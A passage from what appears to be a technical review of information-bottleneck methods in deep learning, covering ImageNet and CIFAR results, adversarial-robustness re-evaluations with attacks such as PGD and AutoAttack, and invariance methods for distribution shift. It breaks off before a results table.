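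VIB's penalty was about 45 bits per image at its best setting, compared with over 10,000 bits at β = 0, so the classifier needed very little of the information in the frozen features.

Weingarten, Yakhini and colleagues (2025), in *The Supervised Information Bottleneck*, ran a similar experiment against a competitive deterministic network. They also froze the encoder, tried eight values of β for VIB and values of ρ from 1 to 7 for CEB, and trained five models per setting. On ImageNet and a set of film reviews, the bottlenecks mostly lowered test accuracy. This conflicts with Fischer, who reported that switching to CEB could raise accuracy. Weingarten and colleagues had no obvious reason to favour the deterministic network, since they were proposing their own bottleneck, which adds a reward for less confident predictions and lost less accuracy than VIB or CEB. Their result does not cover training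 from scratch, because a bottleneck cannot change which image features the network learns when the encoder is frozen.

### Eighty-six ImageNet models

Fischer and Alemi trained six ordinary networks and 80 CEB models from scratch and compared them, using ResNet-50 and the deeper ResNet-152. Some networks had double-width layers, and some were trained with AutoAugment, a set of automatic alterations to the training images.

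Besides the clean test images, the experiments used two harder tests. ImageNet-C applies 15 corruptions, such as blur, fog and pixel noise, to the test images, each at five strengths. ImageNet-A contains 7,500 unaltered photographs that expose common weaknesses of ImageNet models. The table gives error rates in per cent, first for the ordinary network, then for CEB.

| Network | Clean | ImageNet-C, average | ImageNet-A |
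|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no augmentation | 24.0 → 22.8 | 60.9 → 56.9 | 96.8 → 94.9 |
| ResNet-50, augmented | 22.5 → 21.9 | 50.8 → 49.0 | 94.2 → 92.0 |
| ResNet-50, augmented, double width | 21.8 → 20.2 | 48.9 → 45.5 | 89.8 → 88.1 |
| ResNet-152, no augmentation | 22.4 → 21.6 | 56.8 → 51.9 | 93.4 → 91.5 |
| ResNet-152, augmented | 20.7 → 19.9 | 45.2 → 43.3 | 87.1 → 86.5 |
| ResNet-152, augmented, double width | 20.7 → 19.3 | 45.5 → 41.8 | 84.6 → 82.0 |

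CEB lowered the error in all 18 comparisons. On corrupted images, augmentation helped more than CEB. On ResNet-50, augmentation cut the ImageNet-C error by 10.1 points, while CEB alone cut it by 4.0. The gains overlap, since adding CEB to augmentation cut the error by only another 1.8 points. Doubling the width of the augmented network cut the error by 1.9 points, and adding CEB to the wider network cut it by another 3.4.

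Fischer and Alemi conclude that CEB's gains grow with the size of the network. Their results support this for width but not clearly for depth. Without augmentation, CEB reduced clean error by 1.2 points for ResNet-50 and 0.8 for ResNet-152. Doubling the width of the ordinary ResNet-152 did not improve its clean error, which they read as a sign of overfitting. They used the same learning-rate schedule and weight decay throughout, so part of CEB's advantage on wide networks may be regularisation that retuning the baseline could also provide.

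Networks that are more accurate on clean images usually do better on corrupted ones too, and most of CEB's gain with augmentation is what its clean accuracy would predict. Going from the ordinary augmented ResNet-50 to the ordinary augmented ResNet-152 lowered clean error by 1.8 points and ImageNet-C error by 5.6, or about 3 points for each clean point. At that rate, the 0.6 points that CEB took off the augmented ResNet-50's clean error should come with a 1.9-point drop in ImageNet-C error, and the measured drop was 1.8. Without augmentation, CEB lowered ResNet-152's ImageNet-C error by 4.9 points, more than the 2 or so that the same calculation predicts.

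Fischer and Alemi also compared each ordinary network with the CEB model closest to it in clean accuracy. In their plots, the CEB models had higher average accuracy on corrupted images, and their confidence matched their accuracy better. CEB therefore seems to give some resistance to corruption beyond its effect on clean accuracy, though the amount varies with the type of corruption. For ResNet-50 without augmentation, error fell by nearly 8 points under three kinds of pixel noise but by only about 1 point under defocus blur and glass blur.

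The comparison favours CEB slightly, because Fischer and Alemi picked the best of ten values of ρ by clean test accuracy but ran each ordinary network only once. If ten equally good models differed only by seed, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, the best would score about 0.15 points above average. That is small next to a gain of 1.2 points but is a quarter of a gain of 0.6. Some of this luck carries over to ImageNet-C, because it consists of altered copies of the same test images. Fischer and Alemi ran each setting once, so they report no variation across seeds, and the case for a real effect depends on the agreement across six designs.

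These figures come from the journal version of the paper, which also revised the corruption results. For ResNet-50 with CEB and no augmentation, the journal version reports an average ImageNet-C error of 56.9%, compared with 61.5% in the preprint by Fischer and Alemi. The clean error is the same in both.

### VIB as other groups' baseline

Researchers often compare new methods with VIB, and their VIB runs are the nearest thing to independent replication. Jeong and colleagues compared it with AENIB, which adds a nuisance code and a decoder to VIB. In 2025, Sefidgaran and colleagues compared it with their penalty, which uses a mixture of Gaussians as the reference for each class. *Refining the Information Bottleneck via Adversarial Information Separation* compared it with AdverISF. The table gives error rates in per cent.

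| Test | Plain network | VIB | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6.1 | 6.0 | 5.0 (AENIB) |
| CIFAR-10-C | 16.0 | 15.2 | 12.3 (AENIB) |
| CIFAR-100 | 25.1 | 26.0 | 22.6 (AENIB) |
| CIFAR-100-C | 41.3 | 42.2 | 35.8 (AENIB) |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional network | 38.8 | 37.4 | 31.9 (Gaussian mixture) |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 17.6 | 17.1 | 15.2 (Gaussian mixture) |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 54.6 | 54.2 | 50.3 (Gaussian mixture) |
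| CIFAR-10, 100 training images | 76.7 | 74.2 | 72.0 (AdverISF) |
| CIFAR-10, 1,000 training images | 54.9 | 51.6 | 48.1 (AdverISF) |

With full training sets, VIB changed the error by between −1.4 and +0.9 points, and on CIFAR-100 Jeong and colleagues found it worse than no bottleneck. It helped more with 1,000 or fewer training images. Researchers promoting a competing method have little incentive to tune VIB well, so these figures may understate how much it can help. The new methods' larger gains may be overstated, since only their inventors tested them in these papers.

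Sefidgaran and colleagues averaged five runs without reporting the spread, and gave the best average test accuracy across all penalty weights. On two further image datasets, USPS and INTEL, their method improved accuracy by 1.5 and 2.0 points over no regulariser, while VIB improved it by 0.4 and 0.3. A version of VIB with class-dependent references scored between VIB and their method every time, which suggests that the choice of reference matters in practice.

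Their baselines were weak, however. The plain ResNet-18 reached 82.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while Fischer and Alemi's deterministic network, which was larger and trained with augmentation, reached 94.4%. Any regulariser can more easily improve an under-regularised network, so the 2.4-point gain might not carry over to a well-trained one.

In the AdverISF experiments, which used ten seeds per setting, the ranking of the methods depended on the amount of training data. With 30 examples of concrete strength, AdverISF was far ahead, and VIB led a plain network by less than two standard errors. VIB explained 27% of the test-set variance and the plain network 21%, with standard deviations over seeds of 7 and 9 points. With 500 examples, the plain network did best, explaining 89%. On a synthetic dataset, VIB did worse than the plain network at three of the four training sizes.

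AdverISF's most impressive result, on cement design, has the weakest baseline. The plain network fitted its training data perfectly but explained only 6% of the variance in the validation data, so it had hardly any effective regularisation. VIB explained 81% of the validation variance, slightly more than AdverISF. AdverISF outperformed VIB only on the final test, which used nine new experiments.

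### AENIB on corrupted and unfamiliar images

AENIB reduced error most on the most heavily corrupted images, from 26.5% to 19.5% at the highest of the five corruption strengths in CIFAR-10-C. Jeong and colleagues also compared AENIB, which had an average error of 12.3%, with two augmentation methods. AugMix, which combines altered copies of each training image, had an average error of 15.1%. PixMix, which mixes in extra pictures of patterns and fractals, had an average error of 10.3%. Adding AENIB to PixMix lowered the error to 8.1%, so here too the effects partly add up.

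On three newly collected versions of the CIFAR-10 test set, which have no artificial corruption, AENIB beat PixMix by about 1 to 1.5 points. PixMix's lead is therefore specific to corruptions like those in the benchmark.

The gains were much smaller on ImageNet. Jeong and colleagues trained two sizes of vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a set of patches. With AENIB, the smaller model's error on clean images stayed at 25.1% and the larger model's rose from 21.8% to 21.9%. Their corruption errors on ImageNet-C, which are measured relative to an older network's errors, fell by 0.7 and 1.1 points, respectively.

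AENIB and VIB both use VIB's compression penalty, so the penalty cannot explain why AENIB did so much better on CIFAR-10-C. The difference must come from AENIB's reconstruction and adversarial losses, or from the changes to the network that its nuisance code requires.

Jeong and colleagues tested the detection of unfamiliar inputs on OBJECTS, a benchmark in which a CIFAR-10 model must accept corrupted CIFAR-10 images as familiar and still flag digits, clothing, textures and corrupted CIFAR-100 images. The best earlier method had an average AUROC of 0.784 over those four sets. With a new score computed from the classifier's output, an ordinary network averaged 0.773, VIB 0.799 and AENIB 0.824. Adding a score for how typical the nuisance code was raised AENIB to 0.872. Nearly half of AENIB's advantage over the ordinary network therefore came from nuisance information, which a bottleneck is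 meant to discard.

### Concept bottlenecks

In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) applied the information bottleneck to concept bottleneck models, which predict the label from human-named concepts. They added a penalty on the information the concepts contain about the image, in two versions, and trained every model five times from scratch.

On CUB, a set of bird photographs, both versions raised the label accuracy of all seven designs, by 0.4 to 4.7 points. On aPY, a more varied set, the two simplest designs gained 5 to 6 points, but the three most accurate changed by only −0.2 to +1.0. On AwA2, a set of animal photographs, accuracy fell in seven of the 14 comparisons. The penalised models beat the originals consistently only on CUB, although Galliamov and colleagues write that they "consistently outperform" them.

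Many of their standard deviations round to 0.000, which is hard to believe because it means that five networks trained from scratch ended within about 0.05 percentage points of each other. The ordinary models' standard deviations were often larger, up to 1 point.

The measurements also do not support compression as the cause. Galliamov and colleagues estimated how much information the concepts and hidden layers contained about the image, and some of the ordinary models were more compressed than the penalised ones. They respond that the ordinary models "over-compress" and lose useful information. A benefit from compression should change with the amount of compression, but varying the penalty's weight over six values gave inconclusive results.

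One version of the penalty trained badly until the researchers stopped its entropy term from influencing the encoder. Judging by the formula, the encoder is then trained, at their setting of β = 0.5, on only the ordinary label loss plus the concept loss at half weight. Halving the weight of the concept loss could raise label accuracy even without a bottleneck.

### Compression or injected noise

Unlike a plain network, a bottleneck model adds noise to its code and is trained with a penalty on the information the code carries about the input. Noise alone has long been used as a regulariser, so a gain over a plain network does not show that removing information about the input helped. Kirsch, Lyle and Gal (2020) wrote in *Unpacking Information Bottlenecks* that it was unclear whether the benefits came from the bottleneck principle or from some unrelated mechanism.

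Kirsch and colleagues argue that the entropy of a continuous code is meaningful only if the code contains noise, and their experiments show that the entropy penalty depends on this noise. When they lowered the entropy of a noise-free code, the training error did not change until rounding errors set in, because a network can shrink such a code without losing information. After they added noise of a fixed size, shrinking the code raised the error. Simply adding Gaussian noise to the features and penalising the squared length of the result was enough to produce the trade-off between compression and performance that the theory describes.

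The noise matters more during training than at test time. *Drop-Bottleneck* (2021) compresses by dropping features and has a deterministic version for use after training. In tests on partly covered images, stronger compression made the irrelevant content harder to recover from the code, and the deterministic version kept most of this effect. Fischer and Alemi also turn the noise off at test time, so their CEB models make predictions as an ordinary network does.

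The effect of the noise is harder to isolate than the effect of the penalty. Setting β = 0 in VIB doesn't isolate it, because training then drives the noise towards zero, so Alemi and colleagues' 78.87% is a second result for a nearly noiseless network. CEB's noise has a fixed size, and a large ρ almost removes the penalty. With the augmented ResNet-152, Fischer and Alemi found that the models with ρ = 3 and ρ from 5 to 8 were all within 0.1 points of each other in clean accuracy. The penalty's weight differs about 150-fold between ρ = 3 and ρ = 8, yet all five models beat the ordinary network by at least 0.7 points. Most of the gain in clean accuracy therefore seems to need the noise but only a very weak penalty. That weak penalty may still matter, because it stops the codes from growing until the noise is negligible, and Fischer and Alemi report no model with noise and no penalty.

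The strength of the penalty may matter more for corrupted images. Fischer and Alemi tested two CEB models with the same amount of noise on CIFAR-10-C, and the corruption score fell from 61.2 at ρ = 5 to 52.0 at ρ = 0 (lower is better). This is the most direct evidence in these papers that compression itself helps, but it comes from only two models, with no ordinary network for comparison. Data augmentation had also exposed both models to changes in brightness and contrast, two of the corruptions in the test. Elsewhere in the paper, Fischer and Alemi report that all their CIFAR-10 models with ρ below 1 collapsed to chance, and they don't explain why the model at ρ = 0 did not.

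## Adversarial robustness claims and their re-evaluation

Early experiments suggested that VIB and CEB made models resist adversarial attacks. Stronger attacks have since overturned much of that evidence.

### How attacks measure robustness

An evaluator first limits how much the attacker may change an image. The most common limit, L∞, caps the change to any single pixel. On CIFAR-10 the cap is usually 8/255, or eight of the 255 steps between black and white. An L2 limit instead caps the Euclidean distance between the original and altered images. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly after the attack.

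The fast gradient sign method (FGS) changes the image in a single step. It moves every pixel by the full limit ε in the direction that raises the model's loss L:

x′ = x + ε sign(∇L)

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, recomputing the gradient after each one and moving the image back within the limit if it falls outside. The search usually starts from a random point within the limit, and each restart repeats it from another. An image counts as robust only if every restart fails. An attack may try to produce any wrong label or a particular one, which is harder.

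Accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on robustness, because an attack can fail even when a damaging change exists. The bound can be very loose when a model has obfuscated gradients. Suppose a classifier first rounds every pixel to the nearest of 256 grey levels. Ordinary images already use those levels, so its predictions on them stay the same. But the gradient is now zero almost everywhere, so FGS and PGD have no direction to follow. The rounding adds no robustness, because an attacker can remove it, find a change of eight whole grey levels that fools the original classifier, and use the same change on the rounded one.

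According to *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026), many published defences turned out to rely on this effect, and AutoAttack became a standard test in response. AutoAttack combines four attacks: two versions of PGD, one that looks for the smallest change that alters the label, and Square, a random search that doesn't use gradients. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) notes that including Square makes obfuscated gradients unlikely to inflate the result. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes AutoAttack as the standard tool of RobustBench, the main benchmark for adversarial robustness.

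*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) found that AutoAttack reduces the accuracy of nearly all models not built for robustness to below 10%. The paper also reports criticism that AutoAttack's changes to images can be large and easy to detect.

The usual defence is adversarial training, in which a model trains on attacked images, but this loses some accuracy on clean ones. In a CIFAR-10 experiment by Madry and colleagues, it lowered clean accuracy from 95.5% to 87.3%, and the model's accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack was 45.8%.

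### Early results for VIB and CEB

Alemi and colleagues attacked the first 1,000 MNIST test images. FGS cut an ordinary network's accuracy to between about 1% and 5%, depending on the limit on perturbation size. VIB networks were more accurate, and the difference grew with β. They also used Carlini and Wagner's optimisation attack, which searches for the smallest L2 change that alters the label. It reduced the ordinary network's accuracy to 0%, while VIB networks remained much more accurate over a broad range of β.

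VIB also resisted the optimisation attack when β was almost zero. The compression penalty had practically no effect at that setting, so compression cannot explain this part of the result. Alemi and colleagues attributed the resistance to the mathematical form of their encoder and classifier.

In an ImageNet experiment, a targeted attack altered 30 photographs to make models classify them as soccer balls. The attack succeeded on 17 of the 30 with VIB, and on all 30 with both the matched network and the original published one. It also required larger changes with VIB, with an average L2 norm of 43, compared with 6 for the matched network and 14 for the original.

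In the other 13 cases, VIB gave a wrong label other than "soccer ball", so its accuracy on the 30 attacked photographs was zero. The larger changes are better evidence of VIB's robustness than these 13 cases, although a search that follows poor gradients can also end with an unnecessarily large change.

Fischer and Alemi made a stronger claim for CEB. They trained large networks on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training and attacked them with 20 steps of PGD. Many of the CEB models beat Madry and colleagues' adversarially trained network, even under the L∞ attack that network was trained against. Under an L2 attack, CEB models had over 80% accuracy, compared with 66% for an ordinary network and 45.7% for the adversarially trained one. Lowering ρ, which strengthens compression, increased robustness, while clean accuracy stayed at about 94% to 95%.

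These results depended on removing batch normalisation, a standard component that rescales each unit's outputs during training. CEB models that kept it rarely exceeded 10% under the L∞ attack. An ordinary network scored 8% without it and 0% with it.

On ImageNet, Fischer and Alemi used a 20-step attack targeting a random wrong label. They report that CEB raised ResNet-152's accuracy under attack from 0.09% to 17.09%, although the CEB figure in their results table is closer to 16%. Most ResNet-50 models stayed below 1%, with or without CEB. Data augmentation, which had helped with corrupted images, made ResNet-152 less robust to these attacks.

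### The 2021 re-evaluation

Korshunova, Stutz, Alemi and colleagues (2021) retested both methods in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models*. On MNIST, they followed the original VIB design and trained ten models at each β. VIB again did far better than an ordinary network under FGS.

However, VIB scored more than 10% against FGS even when the attack could change each pixel by up to 0.5. With pixel values from 0 to 1, that limit allows an attacker to turn every image into the same grey square, so no classifier should beat the 10% expected from guessing. FGS was therefore missing attacks that were certain to exist.

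VIB's accuracy fell to zero under 40-step PGD with a limit of 0.2 and more restarts. Restarts matter much more when few starting points lead to a damaging change than when nearly all do. For example, if each start independently has a 10% chance of fooling the model on a given image, one start leaves 90% of images correctly classified and 50 starts leave 0.5%. With a limit of 0.1 and enough restarts, VIB became less robust than the ordinary network.

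Basic PGD gave another implausible result on CIFAR-10, where some ordinary, undefended networks beat the adversarially trained network's 45.8%. Korshunova and colleagues therefore combined two attacks from AutoAttack with MultiTargeted, which tries each wrong class in turn. They used 5 to 10 restarts and 100 to 200 steps per attack. Ordinary networks then scored zero. The best CEB model, with ρ = 2, scored 15.8%, but results varied widely between models that differed only in random seed.

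Plots of the best CEB model's loss helped explain why basic PGD had failed. The loss was flat over much of the region around an image, whereas the loss of adversarially trained models usually slopes smoothly. Cross-entropy has almost no gradient when a classifier is nearly certain of its answer, so an attack that follows the gradient can stall even if a small change to the image would produce a wrong label. The stronger attacks also used losses based on differences between the classifier's raw scores, which can still provide a useful gradient when the probabilities are close to 0 or 1.

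Korshunova and colleagues concluded that earlier work had overestimated the robustness of bottleneck models and that a bottleneck alone is not a strong defence. They could not determine whether it gives any advantage over an ordinary network. Some CEB models were clearly better on CIFAR-10, but they could not explain the variation between seeds. Part of that variation may have come from the attacks, since all three relied on gradients. The 15.8% is therefore also an upper bound, and Square or another gradient-free attack might have lowered it.

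They used a smaller CIFAR-10 network than Fischer and Alemi and did not test ImageNet, so the 17.09% result for ResNet-152 is still based on one kind of gradient attack. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Information Bottleneck Distillation* (Kuang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports that CEB without adversarial training scored 0% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, which is further evidence against CEB as a defence on its own.

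### Why the robust feature does not always win

Korshunova and colleagues also built a problem with only two input features, where obfuscated gradients would not confuse the analysis. The label is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature, x₁, is uniform between 0 and 10 for the positive class and between −10 and 0 for the negative class, so its sign always gives the label. The second, x₂, lies between −1 and 1, and its sign matches the label 90% of the time. An attacker who can change each feature by 1 can usually reverse the sign of x₂ but rarely that of x₁.

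The best code under the exact bottleneck objective is the sign of x₁, which takes one bit. A trained VIB classifier nevertheless used x₂ as well, which made it vulnerable. A rule that takes the sign of x₁ + x₂ is wrong only 0.5% of the time on ordinary data, but 5% of the time if an attacker ensures that x₂ always has the wrong sign. Korshunova and colleagues suggest that the training algorithm, the approximate objective or the conflict between its two terms might be responsible, but they did not identify the cause.

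Korshunova and colleagues tried a second problem, borrowed from Tsipras and colleagues, in which one robust feature equals the label 95% of the time. Another 100 features are each only slightly informative, with a mean of 0.3 times the label and a standard deviation of 1. An attacker who shifts each of these by 0.6 reverses their correlation with the label. Korshunova and colleagues expected the compression penalty to make VIB focus on the robust feature. VIB was more robust than an ordinary classifier, but only when its noise stayed on at test time, and its clean accuracy was lower.

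There is no reason to expect the exact objective to favor the robust feature here. The sign of the sum of the 100 weak features matches the label 99.87% of the time.

| One-bit code | I(X;Z), bits | I(Y;Z), bits | Accuracy before attack | Accuracy after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust feature | 1 | 0.71 | 95% | 95% |
| Sign of the sum of weak features | 1 | 0.99 | 99.87% | 0.13% |

The two codes retain the same amount of information about the input, but the fragile one contains more information about the label, so it scores better on the information-bottleneck objective at every β. Compression does not remove predictive information merely because an attacker could easily change it.

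### β-VAE and attacks on the code

A similar dispute arose over β-VAE, the autoencoder with a stronger compression penalty. An attack on an autoencoder alters an image slightly so that the decoder reconstructs something visibly different, such as an object from another class. As Korshunova and colleagues recount, Camuto and colleagues found in 2021 that larger values of β made β-VAE more robust, and Kuzina and colleagues challenged this the same year using different measures. Cemgil and colleagues had argued in 2020 that β alone cannot make the representation robust, because the objective does not control how the encoder behaves on inputs unlike the training data. They proposed also forcing the encoder to be smooth.

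Attacks on the code can also fool classifiers. *Evasion Resilience in Variational Bottleneck Injected Deep Neural Networks*, a master's thesis by Szabó (2024), compared ResNets with and without a variational bottleneck. Carlini and Wagner's attack lowered an ordinary ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 86 percentage points, but that of a version with a deep bottleneck by only 5. The FGS attack lowered their accuracies by 75 and 40 points, respectively.

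Oddly, the one-step attack did eight times as much damage to the bottleneck model as the optimisation attack. Szabó attributes this to the optimisation attack making very small changes, which the bottleneck removes. But such an attack should make larger changes when small ones fail, so the result could also mean that its search failed. Without results from PGD with restarts or AutoAttack, it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

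Szabó then used an attack that alters an image so that its code resembles the code of an image from a chosen class. The attack aimed to make the model classify other handwritten digits as ones. The test set contained 1,135 actual ones, but the ordinary ResNet-18 labeled 927 images "1" and the bottleneck version labeled 1,802. Overall accuracy was 62% without the bottleneck and 52% with it. ResNet-50 showed a smaller difference in the same direction. The two versions of ResNet-101 had similar accuracy, but the bottleneck version gave the target label far more often.

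### Bottlenecks combined with adversarial training

Several bottleneck methods remain robust under AutoAttack when combined with adversarial training. Kuang and colleagues compared some of them with TRADES and RSLAD, two robust training methods without a bottleneck, on CIFAR-10 using ResNet-18 and an L∞ limit of 8/255. HBaR replaces mutual information with another measure of dependence, and InfoAT builds a bottleneck into adversarial training. The table gives accuracy in per cent. "Best" is the checkpoint with the highest test-set accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack, and selecting it on the test set slightly inflates the results.

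| Method | Clean, best | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 83.0 | 47.7 | 41.6 |
| TRADES | 83.7 | 49.6 | 47.0 |
| Adversarial training with CEB | 82.9 | 48.9 | 45.9 |
| HBaR | 84.1 | 49.8 | 48.6 |
| InfoAT | 83.2 | 49.9 | 49.7 |
| RSLAD | 83.4 | 51.5 | 51.4 |
| Information bottleneck distillation (IBD) | 83.2 | 52.1 | 52.1 |

Adding CEB to adversarial training raised robust accuracy by 1.1 points at the best checkpoint and by 4.3 points at the final one. Robustness to new images tends to decline late in adversarial training as the model overfits, and CEB seems to slow the decline. Stopping early achieves most of this benefit. TRADES, which has no bottleneck, did slightly better than CEB at both checkpoints.

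IBD, Kuang and colleagues' own method, trains a student network to imitate an adversarially trained teacher. The student learns to reproduce the teacher's label probabilities, including on attacked images. A second penalty, a weighted squared distance, pulls the student's internal features towards the teacher's. Kuang and colleagues derive this penalty from a bound on I(X;Z|T), where T is the teacher's features. The bound penalises information about the input that the teacher's features lack, but not nuisance information they contain, so the penalty need not produce a compressed representation.

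Most of IBD's advantage came from the teacher's label probabilities. When the student learned from the true labels instead, its AutoAttack accuracy fell from 52.1% to 48.4%. With probabilities from a teacher without adversarial training, accuracy was 43.8%. Removing the feature penalty, the part that corresponds to compression, reduced accuracy only to 51.5%, the same as RSLAD's.

The student scored 25.5% under AutoAttack without any adversarial training of its own, while CEB and HBaR scored zero. This is less surprising given that its teacher was adversarially trained and scored 53.1%. Kuang and colleagues also checked for obfuscated gradients. The full IBD model scored 58.3% under the gradient-free Square attack and 55.1% under PGD. If obfuscated gradients had caused its robustness, Square should have lowered its score more than PGD did.

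Takahashi, Takeishi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation*, reproduced IBD and got 51.8% accuracy under AutoAttack, close to the original result. They then added a second teacher trained only on clean images. Their two versions raised clean accuracy from 83.3% to about 84% but left AutoAttack accuracy nearly unchanged, at 51.7% and 51.9%. Training took about 1.5 times as long.

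They also removed the learned weights that determine which teacher features guide which student features. IBD's robust accuracy rose by 0.1 points, so this part of the method seems to matter little, at least with their training settings.

### Recent tests without adversarial training

Zha, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Representation Learning for Spiking Neural Networks based on Conditional Information Bottleneck*, report promising results for a CEB-style penalty in spiking networks, whose units send on-or-off pulses over several time steps. On CIFAR-10, under 7-step PGD with a perturbation limit of 8/255, the penalty raised accuracy from 0.02% to 26.65% with four time steps and to 16.09% with eight. It lowered clean accuracy by 3 to 6 points.

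Both those numbers and the testing resemble the early CEB work. Zha and colleagues used three gradient attacks, FGS and two with seven steps. The on-or-off pulses in spiking networks have no useful gradient, so these attacks must substitute a smooth approximation. If the approximation is poor, an attack can fail on a vulnerable model. A gradient-free attack and many restarts would be a much better test. The attack experiments also left out the VIB-style network, the paper's baseline elsewhere, so they cannot show whether class-specific references matter for robustness.

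Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, tested face classifiers under AutoAttack, with and without a mutual-information penalty intended to stop attackers from reconstructing the training photographs. At the usual limit of 8/255, every model's accuracy was below 0.5%. At three limits smaller than a single grey level, on two datasets with two networks each, the penalised model was less accurate than the undefended one in 10 of the 12 comparisons.

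Lower clean accuracy accounts for some of this, but one result also suggests a measurement problem. For ResNet-18 on the CelebA dataset, a perturbation limit of 0.00001 reduced the penalised model's accuracy from 74% to 46%, while the undefended model lost only about one point. A change that small should hardly matter. If the penalised model adds random noise to its codes, as VIB does, the noise may cause some of its errors, because AutoAttack tries each image several times and counts any error as a success.

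Torp and colleagues conclude that privacy penalties of this kind push models towards features that predict well but are easy to disturb, as the exact objective does in the problem with 100 weak features. Their evidence that compression causes this is weaker, because they measured the statistical dependence between the input and four layers of ResNet-152 on one dataset, and the penalty clearly reduced it only in the last layer.

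## Distribution shift, spurious features and wrong labels

The bound on nuisance information does not cover spurious features, which predict the label in training but not after deployment. Every term in the bottleneck objective is defined over the training distribution, so the objective cannot distinguish a spurious feature from a reliable one.

### Colour and shape

Suppose a model sorts pictures into two equally common classes, and each picture has one of two colours and one of two shapes. In training, colour agrees with the label 90% of the time and shape 75%, with independent errors. After deployment, colour agrees with the label 10% of the time.

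| Representation Z | I(X;Z), bits | I(Y;Z), bits | Accuracy in training | Accuracy after the reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and shape | 1.88 | 0.60 | 90% | 10% |
| Colour | 1 | 0.53 | 90% | 10% |
| Shape | 1 | 0.19 | 75% | 75% |

Colour and shape each take one bit to encode, so colour scores better than shape at every β. Once β exceeds about 0.08, colour alone also scores better than both together. CEB's penalty is also smaller for colour, which has a residual of 0.47 bits, compared with 0.81 for shape.

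A classifier given both features also falls to 10% accuracy, because it predicts from colour whenever colour and shape disagree, so compression does not cause the failure here. But a code that keeps only colour has lost the shape, and retraining the classifier on that code cannot recover it.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average loss. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses training data from several environments, such as different hospitals or cameras. It is designed to learn a representation on which a single classifier is optimal in every environment.

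Suppose colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in one training environment and 80% in another, while shape agrees 75% of the time in both. A classifier that uses only colour should be 90% confident in the first environment and 80% confident in the second, so no single colour-only classifier is optimal in both. A classifier that uses only shape should be 75% confident in both. IRM therefore excludes colour, even though it predicts the label better than shape in both environments.

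Testing this condition exactly would require finding the best classifier for each environment. The usual approximation multiplies the classifier's output by a number w, fixed at 1, and penalises the squared gradient of each environment's loss with respect to w. A colour classifier fitted to the average of the two environments is underconfident in one and overconfident in the other, so changing w would lower the loss in each, and neither gradient is zero.

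Whether a model should ignore colour depends on where people will use it. Koyama and Yamaguchi (2020), in *When can we formulate the Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem as an invariance problem?*, give a condition under which an invariant predictor has the lowest worst-case loss. In their example of a dog photographed on grass, the condition requires that for every possible setting there is another where the dog looks the same but the background adds no information, such as a studio with a green screen. If people will only photograph animals in their natural habitats, the background remains useful and ignoring it reduces accuracy.

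### Where compression helps

*Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) shows that IRM can fail at classification and that compression can fix some of these failures. In its two-dimensional example, the reliable feature is a uniformly random bit that equals the label. The spurious feature is a copy of this bit, flipped with a probability that is below one half and varies between environments.

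A linear classifier centres both features at zero, weights them and takes the sign of the sum. It makes no training errors as long as the reliable feature has the larger weight. With weights of 1 and 0.9, for example, the reliable feature determines the sign whenever the two disagree. All such classifiers have zero error in every training environment, so they all pass IRM's test when error rate is the loss, and adding environments does not help. But if the spurious feature later takes more extreme values than it did in training, it can determine the sign instead.

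The bottleneck solves this example. If the spurious bit agrees with the reliable one 90% of the time, the two together have an entropy of 1.47 bits. The reliable bit alone has an entropy of 1 bit and still gives perfect predictions. The spurious bit has the same entropy but gives wrong predictions 10% of the time.

Here the reliable feature is *fully informative*, meaning that once it is known, nothing else in the input adds information about the label. In the colour-and-shape example, shape is only *partially informative*, since colour adds another 0.41 bits. Ahuja and colleagues argue that the reliable features in most human-labelled datasets are fully informative, because people label a cow by looking at the cow and not at the pasture.

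Some problems need both compression and invariance. Suppose the label is a noisy copy of the reliable bit, one spurious feature is a noisy copy of the reliable bit, and another is a noisy copy of the label. Invariance excludes the copy of the label, and compression excludes the copy of the reliable bit. Ahuja and colleagues therefore combine the two in a method called IB-IRM, which minimises

Σ_e [ R_e + λ (∂R_e/∂w)² + γ Var(Z) ]

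where R_e is the loss in environment e. Their IB-ERM drops the middle term. The variance of Z stands in for its entropy, because a Gaussian has the highest entropy of any distribution with the same variance. However, the variance also falls when a network merely rescales its codes.

### What overlap makes possible

No method can guarantee success if the reliable features may shift freely. Suppose their training values are bounded and a straight boundary separates the two classes with a gap on either side. Many slightly different boundaries fit the training data equally well but disagree about regions with no training data. Any of them could be the true one, and all the new data could fall where the algorithm's choice is wrong. Ahuja and colleagues use this to prove that every deterministic algorithm fails in some possible environment. Linear regression does not have this problem, because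 data from a limited range can determine the slope everywhere.

They therefore assume *support overlap*, meaning that in new environments the reliable features take only values that occurred in training, though perhaps with different frequencies. If every combination of reliable and spurious values also occurred in training, ERM and IRM both succeed in the fully informative case, even when they use the spurious features. If the spurious features can take new values, both fail. IB-ERM and IB-IRM still succeed if the spurious features in training were a linear function of the reliable ones plus independent noise.

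Ahuja and colleagues prove that, when features are partially informative, IRM and IB-IRM succeed in linear regression with enough varied environments, while ERM and IB-ERM fail. IB-IRM is the only one of the four that succeeds with both fully and partially informative features, so they recommend it when the user does not know which case applies.

### Results for IB-IRM

The table gives Ahuja and colleagues' test accuracies in per cent. They assumed, rather than checked, that the last two datasets are fully informative.

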